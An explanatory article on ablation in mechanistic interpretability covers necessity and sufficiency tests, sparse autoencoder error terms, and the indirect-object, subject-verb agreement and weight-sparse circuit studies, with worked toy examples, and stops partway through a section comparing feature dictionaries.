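# Ablation as a test of whether features are sufficient or necessary for model behaviour

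## Features, error terms and the two tests

Ablation means replacing part of a neural network's internal state with a value that does not depend on the content of the current input, then running the rest of the model and measuring how its output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained model's behaviour by the computations inside it, use ablation to test which internal parts a behaviour depends on. They call a part necessary if the behaviour disappears when that part is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed.

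In earlier work, researchers mostly ablated built-in components of the network, such as neurons and attention heads. More recently they have ablated features, which are directions in the model's internal state that a second, smaller network has learned to pick out. Features do not account for the whole internal state. The remainder is called the error term, and how an experimenter handles it can determine the result.

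### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. To compute the logits, the model turns each token in the text into a list of numbers and transforms the list layer by layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and a list of them is a vector, a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

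Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the now standard way of picturing how these parts fit together. At each token position runs a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token's own vector. Every head and MLP reads the sum, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, condenses one layer into a line that leaves out the normalisation steps:

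r(new) = r + Attention(r) + MLP(r)

Each part adds its output to a shared sum without overwriting what is already there, so an early head's output stays in the input to every later layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that parts in layers far apart can therefore be directly connected. Addition also makes ablation easy, since an experimenter can remove a contribution by subtracting it. The subtraction changes the input of every later part, and those parts may respond to the change.

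### Features and what they miss

Single neurons are poor units for explaining a model's behaviour. Zhao gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A widely held explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. This works because only a few features are active at once.

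A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to separate the features packed into a model's activations. Its first half computes a strength for each feature in a large dictionary and sets negative values to zero. Its second half multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training pushes this sum towards the original activation and penalises the total of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. One feature in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is active almost only on apostrophes, though not on all of them. Other features in the same dictionary respond to the apostrophe in "they'll" or in "don't".

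Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result for an activation x as

x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Here each v is a feature's direction, each f is its strength on this input, b is a constant vector, x̂ is the reconstruction and ε is the error term. (Some papers, including *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, call ε an "error node".) The equation holds exactly because ε is defined as x minus x̂. The model's behaviour is therefore unchanged as long as both x̂ and ε are kept.

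In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small open model, the error made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations, even though the dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites a 2024 finding by Gao and colleagues that reconstruction error falls with dictionary size along a power law plus a constant, which would leave some error at any size. An error that is a small share of the variance can still account for a large share of the behaviour, because it may include what a given task uses. Marks and colleagues therefore treat error terms as parts of the model alongside the features, to keep or ablate in the same way.

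### What to put in place of the missing piece

An experimenter who removes a piece has to replace it with some value. Zero ablation sets the piece to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, often one that differs from the current input in a single respect.

Zero is an arbitrary value to use when ablating a whole component. If a head's output stays near some constant on every input, later layers may rely on that constant, and zeroing the head removes it along with the information. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave this reason for preferring mean ablation, which removes only what varies across the dataset, and also found zero ablation noisy in practice. Chan and colleagues (2022) objected to both methods. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*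 (2023) reports their argument that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations that can actually occur. A resampled value comes from a real input, though it may fit badly with the model's other activations on the current input.

The case for ablating to zero is stronger for SAE features, because a sparse feature has strength zero on most inputs. Its mean can be a strength it never takes. For example, a feature with strength 10 on one input in a hundred and zero on the others has a mean of 0.1. Training makes the error term small but practically never zero, so zeroing it is more like zeroing a whole head than switching off a feature.

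Resample ablation can miss parts of a model that are necessary for its behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between the two locates the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden. A part that represents "the answer is a country" has much the same value on both prompts, so swapping it changes almost nothing, even if the model cannot answer without it.

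### Subtracting a feature or swapping the activation

"Ablating a feature" can refer to two procedures. The first subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation and leaves the error term in place. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) defines the new activation as the old one minus the sum of fᵢdᵢ over the chosen features, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. The second procedure runs the SAE, sets the feature's strength to zero, and replaces the activation with the resulting reconstruction, which also removes the error term.

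Suppose an activation is x = (2, 1, 0.5), and an SAE has two features, one along the first axis and one along the second, and no constant term. The feature strengths are 2 and 1, so the reconstruction is (2, 1, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 0.5). If the rest of the model computes a score by adding the activation's first number, its second number and twice its third, the unedited score is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

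| Edit | Activation afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0.5) | 4 |
| Subtract feature 1, keep the error | (0, 1, 0.5) | 2 |
| Swap in the reconstruction without feature 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Swap in the full reconstruction | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |

Subtracting feature 1 lowers the score by 2 points. The swap lowers it by 3, but one of those points comes from removing the error term. The last row shows this, because dropping the error term while keeping both features lowers the score by 1. If the model answers correctly whenever the score is above 1.5, the two procedures give opposite results, because the model still answers correctly after the subtraction but not after the swap.

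In this example, comparing the edited reconstruction with the full reconstruction instead of the original activation brings the effect back to 2. The correction is exact because the toy score is a sum. A real model is not linear, so a feature's effect may depend on whether the error is present.

Sufficiency tests have the same ambiguity. Keeping feature 1 and removing feature 2 gives a score of 3 out of 4 if the error term stays in, and 2 if it is removed too. Feature 1 therefore accounts for either three quarters or half of the behaviour, depending on whether the test keeps the error term.

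The result also depends on the value that replaces the feature's strength. If feature 1 has an average strength of 1.5, mean ablation with the error kept lowers the score only to 3.5. If feature 1 has strength 3 on the input chosen for resampling, resample ablation raises the score to 5.

Researchers sometimes use both kinds of edit in one study. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) test a whole dictionary of features at once. To test whether the features are sufficient, they replace the activation with its reconstruction, which drops the error. To test whether the features are necessary, they replace the reconstruction with its average and leave the error unchanged.

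### Necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree

To test necessity, the experimenter removes the chosen features, keeps the rest, and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. To test sufficiency, they keep or install the chosen features, remove the rest, and measure how much of the behaviour remains or appears. Each test yields a number, which researchers often rescale into a share of the full model's performance, called faithfulness. "Necessary" and "sufficient" then mean that the number is close to one end of the scale.

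The measured effect of an ablation depends on the dataset, the metric and the replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such experiments support no statement about behaviour outside the prompts used. Zhao defines a circuit (a set of model parts claimed to produce a behaviour) as sufficient only "under specified interventions", and treats ablation as a sign of necessity on a particular distribution of inputs. The metric can matter as much as the data. If the model favours the right answer by a wide margin, an ablation can halve that margin without changing any answers, and a researcher who only counts right answers will see no effect.

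The same feature can pass one test and fail the other. For example, features A and B might both be active, with a simple rule determining whether a behaviour appears.

| Rule | Both present | A removed, B kept | B removed, A kept | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A AND B | yes | no | no | no |

Under OR, A is sufficient because it produces the behaviour alone, but it is not necessary because the behaviour still occurs without A when B is present. Under AND, A is necessary because the behaviour fails without it, but it is not sufficient because it does not produce the behaviour alone. The same holds for B, since both rules treat the two features alike.

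In the table, "A removed, B kept" is a single experiment that tests both whether A is necessary and whether B is sufficient. More generally, removing any set of features tests whether everything left is sufficient, and if the experimenter removes them by subtraction, what is left includes the error term. A behaviour that survives the removal of every feature a researcher suspected might therefore depend on other features or on the error term.

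Most real cases fall between OR and AND. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third rule, ADDER, where contributions add up. If A and B each supply half of a score, removing A loses half and keeping only A preserves half, so it makes little sense to ask for a yes-or-no answer on whether A is necessary. Chen and colleagues also find that putting corrupted values into a normal run identifies all the members of AND and ADDER combinations but not of OR combinations. Putting normal values into a corrupted run identifies all the members of OR and ADDER combinations but not of AND combinations. In the language models they examined, OR combinations typically linked backup paths for one function, while AND combinations often joined paths with different and individually necessary functions.

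An experimenter who removes features one at a time can miss both features in a redundant pair, because each can make up for the loss of the other. Removing features in groups solves this problem in principle, but thirty features form more than a billion possible groups.

Sufficiency can be tested by keeping a part while ablating others, or by installing the part's saved value in a different run, and the two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". If the experimenter saves the neuron's output and installs it in a run on random words, the model again predicts "Prize", because the saved value already reflects what the head copied. If the experimenter keeps the neuron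 but ablates the head, the neuron receives the wrong input and the model no longer predicts "Prize". An installed part can therefore pass the test for sufficiency even when the model needs other parts upstream to produce the installed value.

### Indirect objects and the three criteria

The tests on features come from tests on attention heads, mainly those in the study by Wang and colleagues of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Their task was indirect object identification (IOI). The model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Their main metric was the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 examples, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

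Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which carry out roughly three steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others use this signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers ablated only attention heads and left the MLPs running, so "the rest of the model" in their tests means the rest of the heads.

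They had to choose carefully which sentences to average over for the replacement value. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would still have contained the information that some name occurs twice, because this is true of every sentence in the set, and the task depends on it. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, which removed both the identity of the names and the repetition while keeping the grammatical template.

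They judge the circuit by three criteria. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference when only the named parts are running and all other heads are set to their average values.

- Faithfulness: F(C) should be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.
- Completeness: for every group K of heads in the circuit, removing K should affect circuit and model alike, so that F(C without K) stays close to F(M without K).
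- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit there should be some group K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a clear difference.

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient, but a sufficient circuit can still be incomplete. Under the OR rule, a model has two identical routes to the answer, and either route alone is perfectly faithful even though it leaves out the other. The completeness criterion detects the missing route by removing the same set of components, K, from both the circuit and the model and comparing the results. If K is the route already found, nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still reaches the answer through the other route. Minimality tests whether each head in the circuit is needed. A head with a working duplicate looks useless when removed on its own, so the test first removes the duplicate as part of K.

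The circuit did well on the first completeness tests, in which random choices of K, and choices that removed a whole class of heads, produced only small gaps. A greedy search for the worst K then found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. All heads passed the minimality test, some only barely, with an effect of about 1%. A simpler circuit, which left out several groups of heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. This was smaller than the full circuit's gap, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the full circuit. Random choices of K were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

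Checking every K is infeasible for a circuit of this size, and later work has mostly replaced Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion with a simpler one, which measures how much performance remains after the whole circuit is removed. Chen and colleagues use this version, as do Marks and colleagues for circuits made of features. In this form, completeness is a test of necessity, and it is now commonly paired with a test of sufficiency.

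*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applies the necessity test to single features on the same task. An SAE at layer 9 of GPT-2 has features that respond to particular names as the indirect object. Ablating one feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when the name it responds to was the correct answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. When fifteen were ablated together, the correct name still had the higher logit on 98% of prompts, so the paper classes the features as "contributory rather than necessary".

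The verdict is fair for the metric, but the 98% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each feature matters mainly for one name, so most of the fifteen ablations on any given prompt remove something irrelevant to the answer. The 0.67 is more informative, because it is a real contribution compared with the average logit difference of 3.71 but far too small to reverse the order of the two names.

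### What a reading of either test assumes

Anyone who concludes from such an experiment that a feature is necessary or sufficient takes four things for granted.

1. The replacement removes the information. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have left the repetition of a name in place, and a behaviour that survives such an ablation may have survived on what the ablation left behind.
2. The model can process the edited activation normally. If the edit produces a state that no real input produces, the behaviour may fail because the later layers malfunction, whatever the removed feature contributed.
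3. The other parts do not compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, backup heads took over most of their work, and a part with such a substitute looks less important than it is.
4. The features are the right units. If a dictionary splits one concept over several features, as with the apostrophes, or leaves part of it in the error term, then removing one feature does not remove the concept.

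## Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M: keeping a circuit and removing it

Attention heads often have several unrelated functions, so a circuit made of heads is hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features instead and tested each circuit for both sufficiency and necessity. They studied the six-layer model Pythia-70M, and their main task was subject-verb agreement. The model should assign "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The parent", and a lower one after "The parents".

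### The task and the graph

The sentences come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They follow four templates.

| Template | Example | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

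When a phrase or clause separates the subject from its verb, the noun nearest the verb may differ from the subject in number, so the model has to keep track of the subject. The metric is the difference between the log probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms.

Marks and colleagues trained one SAE on the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and three on each layer, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They rewrote the activation at each of these nineteen places as features plus an error term, so the model becomes a graph whose nodes are the features and error terms. Words in the same position of a template play the same role, so a feature active at two positions counts as two nodes.

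### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

To decide which nodes belong in the circuit, the researchers needed the effect of each one on the metric m. They defined it as the change in m when the node takes the value it has on the other sentence of the pair:

IE = m(x with a set to a′) − m(x)

IE stands for indirect effect. If x is "The teacher", then a is the node's value on that input and a′ is its value on "The teachers". Setting a to a′ is a resample ablation. Measuring the effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node, which is too slow for a graph of this size.

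Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. It multiplies the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes as the node changes, by the size of the change:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a′ − a)

Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for all nodes at once. The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from a to a′, which is often false. Suppose a score rises by one point per unit of a feature's strength until the strength reaches 2.5, then stays flat. The feature has strength 10 on one sentence and 0 on the other. Changing the strength from 10 to 0 lowers the score by 2.5 points, but the gradient at strength 10 is zero, so attribution patching gives an effect of zero.

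Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. With ten points, at strengths 0 to 9, the gradient in this example is 1 at three points and 0 at the other seven. The average is 0.3, and multiplying it by the change of −10 gives −3, close to the true −2.5.

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients for their circuits. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports similar accuracy for SAE features in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. Over about 2,500 features in each of layers 5 and 9 of the model's 12, attribution patching estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or higher. This result does not cover the early layers,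 where the method did worst in Pythia.

The circuit consists of all nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. Even if the effects were exact, the threshold could exclude both nodes in a redundant pair, because each effect is that of removing one node alone.

### The two scores

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit C does without the rest of the model:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

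M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. Marks and colleagues computed m(C) by setting every node outside C to its average value and averaging the metric over the dataset. They computed a separate average for each position in the template, so a node at the subject noun is set to its average over subject nouns. For m(∅), every node is set to its average, which leaves the model with information about the template but none about the particular sentence.

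For example, if the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb.

The necessity test applies the same formula to the circuit's complement, which is everything in the model except the circuit. If ablating C lowers the score in the example to 0.85, the complement has a faithfulness of 0.1, meaning a tenth of the behaviour remains without the circuit. Ideally, the circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and its complement has 0.

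Because the averages preserve whatever is the same in every sentence of a template, a circuit can score 1 without the nodes that represent shared information, such as the fact that a verb comes next. Marks and colleagues also left the first two layers (0 and 1) intact when scoring circuits, because nodes there tend to respond to specific words, and the held-out sentences do not always contain the words used to find the circuit. A high score therefore shows that the chosen nodes in the later layers are sufficient when the first two layers work normally.

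*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also studies agreement but defines sufficiency differently. A component is again necessary if mean ablation brings the model's preference for the right verb close to zero. It is sufficient if exchanging its activations between a singular sentence and its plural counterpart has roughly the same effect as swapping the subject itself. As in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, a component can pass this test and still depend on earlier parts of the model.

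### Small circuits and a partial explanation

In experiments by Marks and colleagues, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. When they applied the same selection method to neurons, they needed about 1,500 to account for half the performance. Ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance, while they had to ablate hundreds of neurons to get the same effect.

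The circuit they examined in detail, for agreement across a relative clause, is less complete because they set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes small enough to label by hand. Its 86 nodes describe an understandable procedure. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of a clause or phrase and help move information about the subject's number to the end of it, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares more than 85% of its features with this one, which suggests that the model handles both constructions in much the same way.

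These 86 nodes have a faithfulness of only 0.21. The claim that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour is based on plots of all four templates and their average, so a single template can fall well short of it. The labelled procedure may correctly describe part of what the model does, but about four fifths of the performance on this template depends on nodes outside the circuit.

### Why both the features and the error terms are needed

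Marks and colleagues found that ablating a few features destroyed performance even when every error term stayed in place. This seems to conflict with their finding that removing the error terms from the residual stream also severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that circuits of any size could reach. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which repeats the agreement test with a different gradient method, reports the same pattern.

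The results are compatible if the behaviour needs both the circuit's features and the residual-stream error terms, as under the AND rule. The error terms and the unselected features are not sufficient without the circuit's features, nor are the features sufficient without the residual-stream error terms. A researcher who ran only the first test might conclude that the features explain agreement and the error terms are irrelevant.

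Neither result shows where the model stores the subject's number. The error terms might carry part of it, or they might carry something else that later layers need for any sentence. Removing them might also produce activations that later layers cannot process. Measurements of SAE quality by Marks and colleagues make it plausible that removing error terms damages the model's predictions in general. On ordinary text, replacing the residual stream at a single layer with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, compared with 0.06 to 0.15 for an MLP output and 0.01 to 0.05 for an attention output. The agreement test removes error terms at several layers at once, so the damage can accumulate. Researchers have since studied the content of error terms more directly in Gemma 2 2B.

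The feature result is more specific, because the circuit contains nodes that change the choice of verb when the subject changes from singular to plural. But the result does not show that the features hold all the information about number. The error terms could contain a copy of this information that later layers do not use, or cannot use while the features are at their average values.

### What counts as a small circuit

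Error terms also complicate the comparison with neurons, because an error term is a whole vector but counts as one node, while a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, so they also scored circuits without error terms.

Counting nodes in this way can make a bad SAE look better. When an SAE captures less of the activation, more is left in the error term, which counts as a single node. An SAE whose features are never active leaves everything except a constant in the error term. A "circuit" of one error term per place and position would then reproduce the model perfectly without explaining anything. Marks and colleagues observed a milder version of this relationship, with error terms generally making up a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs.

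The figure of 1,500 neurons depends on what counts as a neuron. An MLP computes a hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, and then mixes the units into an output vector. Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of that output vector as neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the hidden units instead. On the agreement benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, a model more than a hundred times larger than Pythia-70M, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When integrated gradients was also replaced with the method from *RelP*, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

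This weakens the general claim that features give much smaller circuits than neurons, but it does not overturn the result for Pythia-70M, because the model and the SAEs are different. Hidden neurons also have the advantage of leaving no error term, because together they make up the whole hidden layer.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used ablation to change a model's behaviour on purpose. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), starts from a feature circuit for a classifier. A person inspects each feature in the circuit and ablates those they judge irrelevant to the task.

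The researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier that uses Pythia-70M's activations on a short biography to predict whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all professors were men and all nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by learning either profession or gender. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The circuit contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as one active on female-related words in biographies of women. Here they used zero ablation because there were no sentence pairs to supply a replacement value.

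| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Gender accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 means its answers don't track gender. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

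Profession accuracy rose by almost 27 points while gender accuracy fell. General damage could explain the fall, but it would not explain the rise. The classifier had been relying on the ablated features, and it did better at the intended task without them.

Marks and colleagues also retrained the classifier on the original data, where gender still predicted the label perfectly. If gender had remained as easy to read from the activations, the classifier could have learned to use it again. Instead, its gender accuracy fell slightly, to 52.0. The ablation had evidently made gender much harder for this linear classifier to use, though another kind of classifier might still have found it.

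The human judgements also worked well. Choosing 55 features by their measured effect on gender accuracy instead, using balanced data, gave the same profession accuracy and a lower score for the worst group. SHIFT needs no balanced labels, but it needs features that a person can interpret. The researchers gave up on an equivalent version for neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

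### Features that an average leaves out

Marks and colleagues averaged each node's effect over many sentences before applying the threshold. If a feature is crucial on a few inputs but inactive on the rest, its average effect can fall below the threshold, which leaves it out of the circuit.

In one spelling task, Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, sees a few examples, such as "Tartan has the first letter: T", and must then give the first letter of a word that begins with E. The metric is the logit for "E" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. Each feature's effect was estimated by multiplying its strength by its gradient. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, the effects of two features in an SAE at layer 5 were about ten times larger than those of any other feature. A circuit built from these averages would keep those two and ablate the rest. On about 20% of the prompts, however,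 including one with the token "Env", a different feature had the largest estimated effect.

The omitted features had quite different directions from the two main ones. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The omitted feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main feature in only 6% of the failures, whereas nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary did. A search for features with similar directions would therefore have missed most of them. One possible explanation is feature absorption, in which a feature for a particular word takes over from the general feature for words beginning with E.

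These figures show that an average can hide which features matter on a substantial minority of inputs. They are gradient estimates on single prompts, and they do not measure how much performance a two-feature circuit would lose when run on its own, because another active feature might compensate.

### Models trained to have few connections

SAEs add features to a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead tried to make the model's own parts interpretable, which removes the need for an SAE and its error term. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

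They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they trained a mask that switches nodes on or off, rewarding both good performance and a small circuit. They set nodes outside the circuit to their average value over the whole pretraining dataset. This removes more information than using the template averages, as was done for Pythia-70M, because it also removes information that is the same in every example of a task.

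Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with similar pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues also tested removal. Ablating the few nodes in a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance on the circuit's task.

Some of their best evidence came from using a description derived from ablation to predict behaviour on new inputs with nothing ablated. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If this description is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

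Gao and colleagues consider mean ablation an imperfect test. A stricter test would require that an irrelevant node can take any value it had during pretraining without harming the circuit, but in early experiments they found this requirement much harder to satisfy. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because an unusual average value should harm a circuit far more often than help it.

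*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* gives reasons to doubt this kind of reassurance. It applies a similar pruning method to two-layer models trained on simple stories, and includes a nonsense task in which the correct next word is "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning optimises the sufficiency score directly, so it can build a working circuit from parts that the full model uses in other ways. Some nodes changed their role after pruning. One was active on male names in the full model but took negative values on female names in the circuit.

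The normalisation step before the model's output, which rescales the activation to a standard size, helps explain how such small circuits succeed. If pruning removes most of what the model adds to the residual stream, the activation shrinks and the normalisation step amplifies what remains. A few nodes that each contribute a little to the right answer can then determine the output. When the scaling factor was fixed at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same performance.

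Circuits could also fail on inputs slightly different from those used to find them. In a version of the indirect-object task, the model had to predict "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and pruning used only sentences whose names had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits predicted the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender, which works on those sentences but fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on that rule.

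*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 more nodes for the pronoun task.

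## Indirect objects in GPT-2 Small: testing a whole feature dictionary

Researchers built the circuits in Pythia-70M from features they had selected from larger dictionaries. If such a circuit performs badly, they may have selected the wrong features, or the dictionary may not capture information the task needs. Makelov and colleagues examined the second possibility by keeping or removing all of a dictionary's features at once. They used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which attention heads perform it and what information those heads pass on.

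Each prompt has three labels: the indirect object (the right answer), the subject (the repeated name) and the position (whether the indirect object comes first or second). For example, a prompt in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink has the labels Mary, John and first. The unedited model's logit difference averaged about 3.3 on test prompts with a new template and new names, objects and places.

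### The two tests

An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. Makelov and colleagues trained separate SAEs on these vectors and on the heads' outputs. They then edited groups of heads that do the same job, such as all the name movers and their backups, because this has a larger effect than editing one head.

The sufficiency score is the logit difference with each activation a swapped for its reconstruction â, divided by the unedited logit difference. The necessity test averages the reconstruction and keeps the error term:

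a → E[â] + (a − â)

E[â] is the average reconstruction over the dataset, and a − â is the error term for the current prompt. The features no longer supply anything specific to this prompt, so any such information at the edited locations must come from the error term. If the error term contains nothing useful, the model should do as badly as it does when the whole activation is set to its average. If the error term can carry the task alone, the model should do as well as before. The score compares the logit difference L under these conditions:

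necessity = 1 − |L(average) − L(average plus error)| / |L(average) − L(unedited)|

A score of 1 means removing the reconstruction does as much damage as full mean ablation, and a score of 0 means it does no damage.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first depends on the names in the prompt and averages 0 over the dataset, while the second is 2 on every prompt. The logit difference is the first number plus half the second. If the activation is (3, 2) and the SAE reconstructs it as (2.4, 2), the error is (0.6, 0).

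| What replaces the activation | Value | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unedited) | (3, 2) | 4 |
| Reconstruction | (2.4, 2) | 3.4 |
| Average plus error | (0.6, 2) | 1.6 |
| Average only | (0, 2) | 1 |

The sufficiency score is 3.4 / 4 = 0.85, and the necessity score is 1 − 0.6 / 3 = 0.8. An SAE that always outputs the average would score 0 for necessity but 0.25 for sufficiency, because the average alone gives a logit difference of 1. If we measure sufficiency from that logit difference instead of from 0, the score is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8, the same as the necessity score.

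The scores agree because this toy model is linear, so the error term adds exactly what the reconstruction misses. In a real model the scores can differ. Suppose later layers give the full logit difference of 4 whenever the first number is at least 0.5. The reconstruction then scores 1 for sufficiency, but the average plus the error also gives 4, so the necessity score is 0. The reconstruction and the error term are redundant, as under the OR rule.

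A necessity score below 1 does not always mean that the error term helps. An error of (−0.6, 0) would lower the logit difference to 0.4 and also give a score of 0.8, because the formula ignores the direction of the gap. (The 2025 version of the paper uses the average activation in place of the average reconstruction. The two are the same if the error averages zero, as it does here.)

### Dictionaries built from labels

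A sufficiency score of 0.85 is hard to judge on its own. The SAE may be poor, or no sum of a few features may be able to capture these activations. Makelov and colleagues therefore built a benchmark dictionary by hand, using the labels.

To get the feature for "the indirect object is Mary", they averaged a head's activations over all prompts with that label and subtracted the average over all prompts. If the overall average is (0, 2) and the average for Mary is (2.9, 2), the feature is (2.9, 0). They did the same for every other name and for both positions. The reconstruction of any activation is then

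â = E[a] + u(indirect object) + u(subject) + u(position)

where each u is the feature for that prompt's label. Only three features are active at a time, always at the same strength, so this dictionary is less flexible than an SAE. A label that a head does not represent does little harm, because with enough data its features shrink towards zero.

These supervised dictionaries did well on both tests, which shows that a few features can be enough. But labels do not guarantee success, since the reconstructions were poor when the researchers instead labelled prompts by their first, second and third names.

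The benchmark still depends on concepts that people chose, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could use different ones. This matters less for the sufficiency and necessity scores, because an SAE's scores do not depend on the labels. The method also takes work for each new task, which *SAGE* (2024) reduces by removing the need to train an SAE at every location the task involves. *SAGE* applies the approach to Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

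### How the dictionaries ranked

The researchers compared the supervised dictionaries with two kinds of SAE. They trained task SAEs on indirect-object prompts without labels, and general-text SAEs on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

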